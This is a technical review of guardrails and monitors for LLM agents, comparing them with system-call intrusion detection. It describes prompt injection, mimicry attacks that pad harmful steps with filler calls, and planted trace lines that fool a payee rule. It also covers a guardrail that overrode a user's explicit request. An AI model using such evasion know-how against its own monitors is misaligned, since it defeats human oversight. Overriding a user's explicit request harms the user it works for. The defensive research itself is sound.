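Withholding tool results also hides facts that the classifier needs. *The Agent Knew* (2026) proves that a monitor reading the agent's context can do no better than chance until the decisive fact appears there. The guardrail therefore has to get the fact another way. In auto mode, Claude Code itself now checks for uncommitted changes before commands that could discard unsaved work, and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted, since a push that is routine to one destination can be a leak to another. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by adding context of this kind after outside testers found successful attacks, according to its article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

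Another solution is to make the agent put the missing fact in the call. If a delete command refers to its target only by a variable whose value the classifier can't see, auto mode blocks it. The agent can then repeat the command with the path written out.

Delegation creates a similar problem, because a subagent receives the main agent's instructions as though a user had written them. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the real user's messages. It also checks the subagent's work at the end, in case the subagent read hostile content while working.

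### Two other designs

*IntentGuard*, by Cong, Qiao and colleagues, describes a guardrail that checks the agent's plan as well as its tool calls. The guardrail agent in *OSGuard* examines the screen instead.

| Check | What the model reads | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | User messages, tool calls other than simple lookups, the project's instruction file, selected facts from Claude Code | Does a block rule apply, and does an exception or the user's request clear it? |
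| IntentGuard, plan check | The user's exact prompt and the agent's plan | Is the plan plainly malicious? Does it depart from the task? |
| IntentGuard, tool check | A tool's description, then recent calls and conversation with the plan | Is the tool risky? Do the steps together serve a hidden harmful goal? |
| OSGuard's guardrail agent | The user's instruction, a screenshot, a text description of the screen, the proposed action | Is the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe? |

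IntentGuard stores the user's prompt word for word, so no model can distort it by paraphrasing. The run ends if a plan has openly malicious aims. If the plan strays from the task, or the tool check finds a problem, the agent has to write a new plan, up to a set number of times.

In tests with GPT-4o on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated agent tasks and attacks, IntentGuard lowered the attack success rate from 71.5% to 6.2%. Llama Guard 3, a general content filter, lowered it to 8.6%, so most of the reduction did not require a check on intent. IntentGuard had a clearer advantage in task completion. Under attack, agents with IntentGuard completed 58.3% of their tasks, compared with 41.6% for agents with Llama Guard 3. Without an attack, IntentGuard reduced task completion from 79.0% to 75.8%.

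Cong and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time under a simple attack.

| Version of IntentGuard | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All checks | 4.75% |
| No check for malicious plans | 6.25% |
| No check for departure from the task | 26.25% |
| No check of individual tools | 6.50% |
| No check of tool combinations | 7.50% |
| No plan checks at all | 33.25% |
| No checks | 51.00% |

Comparing the plan with the task mattered most. But this attack attaches the planted text to the user's prompt, so it can corrupt the plan from the start. If the agent first encounters a planted instruction in a tool result, the plan check has already run, and only the tool checks, which were much weaker on their own, can catch it.

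One of their examples also shows how easily a guardrail can lead an agent away from what the user asked for. A user asks the agent to free up disk space by deleting all the system logs in a named folder. IntentGuard rejects the plan, the agent clears the user's cache instead, and Cong and colleagues count the task as a success that matches the original intent. The new plan is safer, but the user had specifically asked to delete the logs. Under auto mode's rules, a request that specific could override a soft denial.

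*OSGuard* focuses on mistakes in ordinary tasks, with no attacker. Its guardrail checks for actions that are broader than necessary, touch unrelated data or can't be undone. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50% on 58 actions from tasks with hidden hazards. In one such task, the user asks the agent to delete YouTube pages from the browser history. The history also contains other pages with "youtube" in their addresses, so deleting those too looks like part of the task.

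The guardrail made little difference in full runs of 45 such tasks. Unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, while safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. The result shows that reading the screen is not enough if the model fails to identify which details matter. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

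### Can anyone verify intent?

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that developers should not describe intent as "verified". A system can predict that a payment will stay within a budget and later confirm the amount, but no later record shows what the user had in mind. User feedback is a poor substitute because people judge an action partly by how it turned out, and they may forgive an unrequested action that happened to help.

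Bhatia and Neuman illustrate the difference with Verifiable Intent, a payment standard from Mastercard and Google. The standard uses cryptography to bind the amount, the merchant and the time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, but is not presented as enforcing them. They accept the engineering but object to the name, because it could lead an auditor to think that the system had confirmed what the user meant.

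Fatmi argues that intent is "undecidable" for a guardrail that sees only a standardised action, a policy and the system's state. As in the previous section, the difficulty is that different actions can give the guardrail the same information. Adding the user's request would distinguish some of them.

Other writers appeal to the theory of computation. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, equates predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action with the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Bhatia and Neuman read the survey's argument as an application of Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of programs' behavior rather than of their code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

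This is not specific to intent. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property the theorem covers. Yet a monitor can enforce that limit by adding up the refunds and blocking the first one that would exceed it. It doesn't need to predict what the agent would do in every possible situation. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) distinguishes judging a single run as it unfolds from judging a program over all its inputs. A guardrail that checks each call is judging a single run.

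The theorem matters when a guardrail must approve code before it runs. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the classifier reviews a program once before it runs and does not review the calls the program makes. No classifier could be right about every such program. A classifier could still reject programs it can't analyse, but this would cause some false alarms. Developers can also restrict the programming language, which *The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes as giving up expressive power for the possibility of a definite answer.

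Bhatia and Neuman argue that a verdict on intent would be uncertain even with unlimited computing power, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe it. Their argument does not rely on Rice's theorem either.

### Estimates and stated permissions

An uncertain verdict can still be useful if its error rate is known, because a developer can then compare how often different guardrails fail. But measuring errors requires correct answers to compare the verdicts with. Anthropic took its examples of overeager actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. *OSGuard* used human annotators, who were given only the information the guardrail would have. The error rates therefore measure how often a guardrail disagrees with these people's judgements.

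That is good enough in clear cases. Annotators will agree that a user who asks the agent to pay a supplier does not want the money to go to a thief. But a user who asks for old branches to be cleaned up may never have thought about the copies on the server. There may then be no prior intention to label, and the guardrail can only ask the user. Bhatia and Neuman accept such estimates if systems report them separately from rule checks and require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. They also warn that too many questions will train users to approve everything.

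A guardrail can avoid part of the problem by checking what the user authorised, since the user's words are on record. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) proposes a separate model that is given only the user's message and classifies whether it explicitly confirms the action. Keyword matching would be too crude, because a search for "yes" or "confirm" would miss "go ahead and delete the staging database as we discussed". The drawback of giving the model only that message is that it lacks the discussion the message refers to.

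Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, prefer that users state their intent through policies, approvals and limits on what the agent can access. A rule that allows reading only within a project folder settles which files the agent may read, while a model would have to guess whether reading a system file helps to fix a bug. They also argue that better models can't supply information the user never gave, such as whether a production database is off limits.

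Their evidence from industry is out of date. In April 2026 they found that policies, approvals and access limits each appeared in at least 14 of 21 agent products, and that none of the products had checks that infer intent from the prompt. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans for Claude Code, one of the products they discussed. Their argument about missing information does not depend on the product count.

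Stated permissions need interpretation too. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model writes the rules and misses nearly 30% of the necessary ones. Policies in ordinary language are easier to write, but a model has to apply them. Auto mode combines the approaches. Users tell the classifier in prose which systems they trust and what to block, and can add structural rules that apply before the classifier runs.

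### What a judge gains by reading more

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) notes that the lower limit on errors from the previous section covers everything a monitor receives, including reference records. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested how close language models come to that limit. Each model read a user's request for a personal detail and the reply, then decided whether the reply contained someone else's data. The score averaged accuracy on leaks and on clean replies, so guessing would give 50%.

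When leaked and correct values looked alike, nine models scored about 50%, the best possible result. When the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, a 20-line program scored 100% and the models averaged 60.9%. In a further test, an instruction to check the value's type raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu also gave six models the correct value from the database. They averaged 68.2% without a rule for comparing that value with the reply, and 100% with one. The task concerns leaks, not intent, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind current ones. The results still suggest that a judge needs both the relevant fact and a specific question, which favours detailed block rules over a general request to assess alignment.

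More information stops helping if the attacker can write it convincingly. Suppose a judge reads u, which the attacker can't influence, and w, which the attacker writes. For harmless actions, the probability of seeing both is P(u)P(w | u). An attacker who can imitate the usual w for each u produces Q(u)P(w | u). The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(u)P(w | u) − Q(u)P(w | u)| = ½ Σ |P(u) − Q(u)|

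The first sum runs over all pairs of u and w, and the second over u alone. The attacker's text no longer appears, so reading it can't lower the limit on errors. In the banking example, an attacker can make an email look like an ordinary invoice, so only a trusted record, such as the transaction history, can expose the wrong account number.

This calculation assumes that the judge ignores useless text. A language model may instead treat that text as true, so planted text can make its verdict worse than if it had not read the text.

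Comparing an action with the user's messages can expose an indirect prompt injection, because those messages belong to u. If the user is hostile, the messages belong to w and the comparison reveals nothing. This case requires a standard independent of the user's messages, which IntentGuard's check for malicious plans and the hard denials in auto mode provide. A hard denial blocks sending private data outside the trusted environment, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

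It also matters who writes the standard. Auto mode ignores classifier rules stored in a project's settings, because a downloaded project could include rules that permit its own attacks. It does read the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which can also come with a download. A developer's exception can override one of their company's soft denials. For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to put a structural deny rule in centrally managed settings. That rule blocks the call before the classifier runs.

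## Lessons from monitoring system calls in the 1990s and 2000s

Security researchers began working on a similar problem in ordinary programs thirty years ago. A running program, called a process, must make a request to the operating system's kernel to open a file, send data over a network or start another program. These requests are called system calls. They resemble an agent's tool calls, and a monitor in the kernel can check each system call before it takes effect.

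Attackers often exploited a bug in a trusted program, such as a mail server, and then used the program's privileges. Researchers hoped that such attacks would produce unusual sequences of system calls.

### Learning a program's normal behaviour

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the system calls a program made in normal use and built a database of short patterns from them. They ignored the calls' arguments to see how far the simplest approach would go. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) stored every distinct fixed-length sequence of calls.

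In a toy example of this second version, the program's normal trace is O R R W C O R W C, where O, R, W and C stand for opening, reading, writing and closing a file. A three-call window moves along the trace one call at a time and produces seven sequences. RWC occurs twice, so the database contains six distinct sequences: ORR, RRW, RWC, WCO, COR and ORW.

Now suppose the program produces the trace O R W C O W C. This time it writes to the second file without reading it first.

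| Window in the new trace | In the database? | Closest stored window | Positions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORW | Yes | ORW | 0 |
| RWC | Yes | RWC | 0 |
| WCO | Yes | WCO | 0 |
| COW | No | COR | 1 |
| OWC | No | RWC | 1 |

Two of the five windows are unfamiliar, a mismatch rate of 40%. This rate falls if a short attack is part of a long, otherwise normal trace, so Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred to measure how far the most unusual window was from its closest match. Here this distance is one position out of three. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance reaches a chosen threshold.

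The 1996 version stored less detail. For each call, it recorded which calls had followed one step later, two steps later, and so on. These records are called lookahead pairs. The monitor accepted a new window if every pair in it had been recorded, even if those pairs had never occurred together in one window.

Forrest and colleagues expected short patterns of system calls to be stable because most programs have fixed code, with the calls at fixed places. Their results supported this. Hofmeyr and colleagues sent 112 test messages through the mail program sendmail, which made over 1.5 million system calls. These contained only 1,318 distinct sequences of ten consecutive calls.

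### What the early monitors caught

Hofmeyr and colleagues tested five successful attacks on three programs, two failed attacks, and a fault that forwarded mail in a loop. All eight produced windows of system calls that were not in the database. In most of the successful attacks, the most unusual window differed from its closest match in five to seven of its ten positions, but in the weakest case it differed in only two.

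Hofmeyr and colleagues could not use their test messages to measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms in normal use, so they recorded two weeks of print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They set the threshold just low enough to detect the one attack they had on the printing program. The monitor raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training data from 700 to 1,400 jobs halved the rate. Some of the alarms pointed to real faults, such as a full disk. Hofmeyr and colleagues called these rates tentative because they came from one program and one attack.

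Longer windows make a monitor more sensitive but cause more false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji measured this in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (2007), using system calls recorded on a name server, a program that looks up internet addresses. They trained both kinds of monitor on 21 days of calls and tested them on another 12 days. The table shows the false alarms per day if every unfamiliar pattern raises one.

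| Window length | Full windows | Lookahead pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 9.07 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 34.24 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 307.33 | 3.85 |

Lookahead pairs cause fewer false alarms because they accept many more sequences, but this also gives an attacker more sequences to choose from.

A database from one site may not suit another. Hofmeyr and colleagues compared databases for the same printing program at MIT and the University of New Mexico. The two databases shared only 141 six-call windows, which made up 29% of one and 40% of the other.

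Some attacks leave a program's sequence of system calls unchanged. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss intruders who logged in with someone else's password. They also expected it to miss attacks that seized a file just before a program restricted access to it, because the program would still make its usual calls.

### Models derived from the program's code

Learned databases cause false alarms because training rarely covers everything a program legitimately does. In 2001, Wagner and Dean proposed deriving the model from the program's code instead. Their method, called static analysis, examines the code without running it to work out which sequences of calls it could produce, and the monitor accepts all of them. Inoue and Somayaji (2006) explain in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that an uncompromised program has almost no way to cause a false alarm, because it can only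 follow its own code.

The first version was slow. *Anomalous System Call Detection*, by Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, cites an overhead of more than an hour for a single sendmail transaction. Later designs reduced the overhead to acceptable levels in most cases and no longer needed the source code. Simplified models also accepted impossible paths, which are sequences that no real run could produce. For example, if two parts of a program call the same function, a simplified model may allow the program to enter the function from one part and return to the other.

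Even an exact model of a program accepts paths that the program almost never takes in normal use. Every normal run follows the code, so the windows of system calls that a monitor learns from normal runs are a subset of those the code could produce. A monitor that accepts every window the code could produce therefore raises fewer false alarms than one that accepts only the learned windows, but it misses every attack that the learned monitor would miss, and perhaps others.

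According to Inoue and Somayaji, only one of the successful attacks in the 1996 paper, the one that injected new code into sendmail, could reasonably have been detected by a model derived from a program's code. The others misused features that the programs already had, such as a mail alias that passed incoming messages to a decoding program. The learned monitor detected these attacks because those features were rarely used in normal operation. A learned monitor also detected a backdoor in a remote-login program, even though the backdoor's code was already in the program during training.

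### Mimicry as an intersection of two sets

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, considered an attacker who knew how the monitor worked. They assumed that the attacker could approximate the monitor's database by running the same software elsewhere, and could take control of the program without causing an alarm. The second assumption often holds because exploiting a memory bug can redirect a program without making any system calls.

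Let A be the set of call sequences that the monitor accepts, and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An attack can escape detection exactly when the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M is usually large because an attack has many equivalent versions. The attacker can reorder some calls, replace some with others, and add fillers, which are calls that don't affect the goal. If the attack needs the calls m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub>, …, m<sub>n</sub> in that order, and N is the set of fillers, then M includes every sequence of the form

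N\* m<sub>1</sub> N\* m<sub>2</sub> N\* … N\* m<sub>n</sub> N\*

where N\* means any number of fillers, including none. In the toy example, suppose an attacker needs to open a file and write to it. The database has no window in which W directly follows O. But if reading the file does no harm to the attack, the attacker can use O R W, which is in the database.

Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could be used as filler in an attack, because most calls can be made to fail without any effect and the monitors they knew of did not check whether a call succeeded.

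They could also search for an overlap automatically. A and M can each be written as a finite automaton, like the rules on order described earlier. The search runs the two automata side by side to find a sequence that completes the attack before the monitor raises an alarm. The search took less than a second in their experiments.

Wagner and Soto tested this on pH, a monitor based on lookahead pairs that slows a process down as unfamiliar patterns build up. They trained it on two days of file downloads from an FTP server and confirmed that it detected a publicly available attack. Their first search found no version of that attack that pH would accept, because three of its calls could not be reached through the patterns in the database. They then changed the attack's goal from opening an interactive session to adding a privileged account to the password file.

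The search now found a sequence of more than 130 calls, only eight of which carried out the attack. A checker that was stricter than pH because it used full windows found no mismatches, so changing the alarm threshold would not have helped.

The failure of the first search showed only that pH would detect one version of the attack, though it could easily have been mistaken for proof that pH was secure. To rule out mimicry, a defender has to include in M every outcome that an attacker would accept, which is much harder than listing known attacks.

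Wagner and Soto did not build a working attack from the sequence or run it against a protected machine. They also tested only one attack, one server and one monitor. Their result shows that the gap existed but not how often real attackers could have used it.

The monitor also ignored the arguments to system calls, so it could not distinguish opening a shared library to read it from opening the password file to change it. Some harm requires no unusual calls. Wagner and Soto, for example, imagine a compromised mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive.

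### Attempts to close the gap

Mutz and colleagues built a monitor that checked the arguments of system calls. It learned the usual length, characters and structure of text arguments, such as file names, and the usual values of others, such as user IDs. It combined these measures into a probability that a call was abnormal. Because it judged each call separately, surrounding a suspicious call with filler calls did not change its score.

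Mutz and colleagues compared their argument monitor with a monitor based on call sequences, using a 1999 collection of recordings from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The argument monitor detected all 25 attacks and raised 39 false alarms, while the sequence monitor missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. But the attacks all exploited buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than a memory area can hold. Such attacks often leave long or strange text in the arguments, which makes them easier for an argument monitor to detect. Mutz and colleagues left out attacks that obtained secrets through normal use of a badly configured system, because their monitor could not detect them.

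In a test on the researchers' own small server, the monitor detected all three attacks but raised 15 false alarms in about five hours, after an hour of training. Logging in as a new user was enough to cause one. An attack with normal-looking arguments could still escape detection. In the banking example, a thief's account number has the same length and format as a supplier's, so checking the argument's form would not detect the theft.

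Other monitors checked where in the program a call came from. A process keeps a call stack, a record of the functions it is running and where in the code each will return. Injected code normally has a different call stack from the code it imitates. *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, by Gao, Reiter and Song, compared monitors that used different amounts of this information. On one version of the Apache web server, an attack needed at least 28 calls to escape a monitor that checked the call stack and remembered one previous call. When the monitor remembered two or more previous calls, no version of the attack could escape.

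Gao and colleagues also showed that attackers could forge the information in the call stack. Forging it makes the attack code longer, so the code may no longer fit in the memory available to the attacker. The researchers assumed that training had covered all normal behaviour, so their comparison does not show how many false alarms the stricter monitors would cause.

Static analysis can also restrict system call arguments. Inoue and Somayaji describe a method by Giffin and colleagues that works out some argument values from the code and from information available when the program starts. The monitor can then reject any other value. This helps when the program determines the value, but not when the value legitimately comes from outside, such as a file name in a user's request.

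Giffin, Jha and Miller (2006) automated the search for attacks that a monitor would miss. In *Automated discovery of mimicry attacks*, they described the attacker's goal as an unsafe state of the operating system instead of a list of calls. Their program looked for any sequence of calls that the monitor would accept and that led to that state. This removed some of the guesswork from Wagner and Soto's test, in which a person had to think of a different attack after the first search failed. When an undetected attack existed, the program often found it in under two seconds. They intended it for evaluating monitors, and it did not fix the gaps it found. A defender still has to describe the unsafe states and what each call does.

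Inoue and Somayaji argued that the concern with mimicry attacks had made monitors worse in other ways. Learned monitors that used more information needed more training and tended to raise more false alarms. Models derived from code avoided false alarms but missed attacks that used a program's existing features. Inoue and Somayaji recommended combining several simple monitors, each tuned to raise few false alarms even if it missed more attacks.

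Hofmeyr and colleagues had already worked out how errors combine when detectors are layered. If each of n layers independently misses a share p of attacks, together they miss a share pⁿ, so three layers that each miss 20% would miss only 0.8%. False alarms roughly add up, so three layers that each raise one a day raise about three a day in total. But an attacker who knows all the layers can look for one sequence that passes every one, and then the layers' misses are no longer independent.

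### What survived in practice

Monitors that learned normal behaviour were not in wide use by 2006, unlike firewalls, virus scanners and protections against memory attacks, all of which determined attackers could also get around. Inoue and Somayaji attribute this more to the work of training the monitors and the expectation of false alarms than to mimicry. They did not survey administrators, but their explanation fits the measurements above, since even a few false alarms a day can outnumber rare real attacks.

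System-call filters had more success. Mutz and colleagues mention early systems from 1996 and 2003 that built a list of permitted calls for each application with the user's help. Linux now includes a filter called seccomp, and since 2012 programs have been able to give it rules that allow or block calls by type and simple argument values. The Chrome browser uses seccomp on Linux, Android applies it to apps, and Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, turns it on by default.

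Such a filter applies the same rules to each call, much like the single-call rules for agents. It doesn't learn what is normal or remember earlier calls. Once a filter is in place, the process can add restrictions but can't remove them. The filter can't read a file name, because the system call contains only the memory address where the name is stored. Sandboxes therefore combine filters with other limits on which files and networks a program can reach.

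These limits work differently from a monitor that tries to recognise attacks. If a process has no permission to start another program, no sequence of fillers will give it that permission. The filter removes from A every sequence that contains a forbidden call, so any goal that needs such a call becomes unreachable. This protection depends on choosing the right limits. A filter that allowed every type of call the FTP server normally made would not have stopped Wagner and Soto's revised attack, but a sandbox that prevented the server from changing the password file would have, regardless of the order of the calls.

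### How far the comparison with agents holds

The order of actions is weak evidence of an attack, for both processes and agents, when a monitor ignores the arguments and where the data came from. A process uses the same type of call to open a library as to open the password file, and an agent uses the same type of call to pay a supplier as to pay a thief. For processes, researchers could partly fix this by checking the form of the arguments. That check is often of little use for agents, because harmful values can look ordinary. Checking where the data came from is more useful, since the thief's account number comes from an email while the supplier's appears in the transaction history.

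Wagner and Soto also recommended that monitors record which calls fail, because attackers could conveniently use failed calls as filler to disguise an attack. A guardrail for agents can easily do the same if it has access to tool results, which the payee rule already uses.

The comparison is weaker for normal behaviour. A mail server runs the same code every day, but an agent chooses its next action from the text it has read, and its user can ask for something new at any time. Hofmeyr and colleagues chose to monitor programs because users' behaviour is more varied and changes more. A general-purpose agent is more like a user in this respect. A monitor that learns from an agent's past runs, as Agent-Sentry does, is therefore likely to encounter more unfamiliar but harmless sequences than one that monitors a print program. An agent that only processes refunds should be easier to profile.

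Deriving a model from code is also less useful for most agents. The harness's code lets the language model call any available tool at any point, so an exact model of that code would accept almost every sequence. CaMeL is an exception because it writes a program for each request, and that program limits the sequence of calls as fixed code did for Wagner and Dean. But an attack can still pass a harmful value to the program's existing steps, just as the early attacks on sendmail used features already in its code.

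How easily an attacker can find fillers depends on the agent's tools. A bank agent that can look up transactions has at least one harmless action to add before a payment, while a coding agent with command-line access has a nearly unlimited number. If an agent has only a few tools and each changes something important, fillers are scarce and a rule on order is harder to get around. A developer can also require steps that an attacker can't complete, such as approval from a second person.

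Attackers also have less control over agents than over compromised processes. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker's own code would make all 130 or so calls as planned. Someone who plants text in an email has to get the agent to make each call, and every extra step gives the agent another chance to ignore the instructions or return to the user's task. Long mimicry attacks should therefore be less reliable against agents, unless the model itself is the adversary.

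System-call monitors had no real equivalent of the user's request to an agent. A mail server handles messages from anyone, and its monitor had no information about what a particular run was supposed to achieve, so it could check only whether the calls were normal for that program. A guardrail for an agent can check whether an action makes sense for the user's request. If a user asks for a summary of a document, the guardrail can block all payments during that run, even if the same agent makes payments every day.

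In Wagner and Soto's terms, the set of accepted sequences, A(u), can now depend on the user's request u. An attack has to fall within A(u), which can be much smaller than the set of everything the agent normally does. This rules out many attacks when the request is specific, but far fewer when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says.

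## Evidence from replaying recorded agent runs

Researchers can test a guardrail without running an agent by replaying saved traces. They pass each trace through the guardrail step by step and compare the guardrail's verdicts with the benchmark's labels, which mark the runs that contained a successful attack. Replay is inexpensive and lets researchers compare several rules on exactly the same behaviour. AgentDojo alone comes with about 36,700 recorded runs.

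A replay is accurate only up to the first blocked call. After that, the recording shows what the agent did when nothing stopped it, whereas a live agent might try another route or give up. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) counts an attack as stopped and the user's task as failed once its monitor blocks a call. This may overcount both stopped attacks and failed tasks.

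They also tested their monitor live, on agents that handle customer requests under written procedures. In the healthcare tasks, the monitor reduced the share of permitted requests completed from 90% to 83%, because the agent could have tried again after a block but did not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the monitor caught 54.7% of 95 recorded unsafe runs, yet in the live tests agents with the monitor handled 98% of forbidden requests safely, compared with 32% without it. The two tests used different samples and scoring, so the gap does not measure the effect of blocking, but it shows that replay results are a poor substitute for live tests.

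A good result in replay also does not show how well the guardrail would stop an attacker who is trying to get past it, because the planted texts in a recording predate the guardrail.

### Five general rules on three collections

Kekatos and colleagues replayed traces through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. Their five general rules all require approval before a risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating or reconfiguring a device.

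The replays used AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o and two other collections, STAC and R-Judge. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of ordinary-looking tool calls that ends in a harmful one. According to *StepGuard*, R-Judge contains 571 labelled records, each with a user's instruction, the agent's actions and the environment's responses.

| Collection | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs or safe records flagged |
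|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The STAC figure means little by itself, because a rule that flagged every action would score 100%. Three other monitors flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly, which confirms that the software applies the rules correctly but doesn't show that the rules are good.

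The AgentDojo average hides large differences between settings.

| AgentDojo setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The detection rates also overstate how well the rules detect attacks, because an attack counts as detected if any action in the run triggers a rule. In banking, that action may be a payment the user asked for. Most harmless banking runs trigger a rule, so many of the attacked runs would probably have triggered one even without the attack.

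The same problem affects the timing results. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier. Kekatos and colleagues treat this as a chance to prevent the attack, but blocking an earlier, legitimate action might not stop it.

The results also depend on the keyword-based canonicalisation described earlier. Besides the "ack" error, the monitor had counted looking up past transactions as a financial action because the tool's name contained "transaction". After correcting both errors, Kekatos and colleagues compared the keyword classes with labels they had assigned by hand to 54 tools, and the two agreed on 47. Using the hand labels raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but it raised the benign firing rate even more, from 29.3% to 43.9%. More accurate classification did not make the rules more selective, because harmless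 tasks also involve sending emails and moving money.

### Why the order of actions hardly mattered

The five rules depend on order because they require an approval before a risky action. But none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the rules flag every risky action, as a simple list of keywords would.

| Information in the trace | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
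| Payee or recipient | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Time of each event | None | None | None |
| State before and after each action | None | None | None |

Better record-keeping would not add approvals to AgentDojo, because the user sends one message and the agent then works without further input. STAC's users send several messages. When Kekatos and colleagues searched these messages for approval language instead of relying on tool names, the number of chains with a possible approval rose from 6 to 70. But the user gave permission before the harmful step in only three chains.

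Approvals are much more common in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that requires agents to get the user's confirmation before they change a record. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%), the user gave permission before the change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show whether a rule about approvals would detect attacks. A proper test would need τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks in the same collection.

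No recorded data was available for testing rules with time limits, so Kekatos and colleagues tested them on logs they wrote themselves. These tests show that the monitor handles time correctly, but not that such rules catch real attacks. The researchers propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event, including its time, the approval it relied on and the state before and after it. The poor results for the general rules are weak evidence against rules on order because the recorded traces barely tested such rules.

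### The gain from data origin

The traces contain more information about where values came from. In banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule on financial actions with the payee rule described earlier. In the office workspace, they replaced the rule on sending data with one that flags an email only if its recipient has not appeared in a directory field of an earlier tool result.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
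|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: any financial action without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | 1.80 |
| Banking: transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.92 |
| Workspace: any sending of data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% | 2.79 |
| Workspace: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% | 3.61 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of attacks flagged divided by the share of harmless runs flagged. For the two banking rules:

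79.2 / 44.0 = 1.80

70.0 / 24.0 = 2.92

An alarm multiplies the odds of a successful attack by this ratio. Suppose one banking run in ten contains a successful attack, so the odds are 1 to 9. An alarm from the general rule raises them to 1.80 to 9, a probability of 16.7%. An alarm from the payee rule raises them to 2.92 to 9, or 24.5%, so about three in four of that rule's alarms would still be false.

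This ratio does not take missed attacks into account. Dividing the share of attacks a rule misses by the share of harmless runs it does not flag shows how reassuring it is when the rule raises no alarm, and a lower result is better. The result is 0.37 for the general rule (20.8 / 56.0) and 0.39 for the payee rule (30.0 / 76.0), so the payee rule's only advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms.

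The banking figures come from only 25 harmless runs, and the confidence interval for the payee rule's benign firing rate alone would allow a likelihood ratio anywhere from about 1.6 to 6.1. A larger sample of 700 harmless banking runs, pooled across models, gives stronger evidence. The payee rule fires only when the general rule would, so it could not add false alarms, but it removed 75 in this sample, a substantial reduction of about 11 percentage points.

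Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs and reported much better results for a rule based on data origin. The rule blocks a consequential call if its target came from a tool result, was not named by the user, and is not among the task's legitimate targets. Across 22 models, the rule cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

The rule took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task, which a deployed guardrail would not have. For a bill in a text file, for example, the rule would already have the biller's account number. The result is best read as an estimate of how well checking data origin can work when the guardrail is given the payees the user needs to pay.

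Even with this help, some attacks succeeded. In 82% of these, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted to change its written answer. The rest used legitimate values in their calls, so the rule had no suspicious target to block. Xiao and colleagues derived a second set of rules from the recorded attacks, and these rules cut the attack success rate to 1.7%. They tested the rules on the same attacks, so this figure does not show how well the rules would handle new ones.

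### When an attacker writes part of the history

The payee rule relies on account data in the trace, but an attacker can write part of the trace. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding one line with the attacker's account number to each of the 403 banking attacks that the rule had flagged. When the line looked like a transaction record, the rule accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94.0% of the runs. In the workspace, a similar line made the recipient rule accept the attacker's address in 99.0% of 203 runs. Quoting or forwarding the record worked equally well. Mentioning the account or address in ordinary prose changed no verdicts, because the monitor recognised only the structured format.

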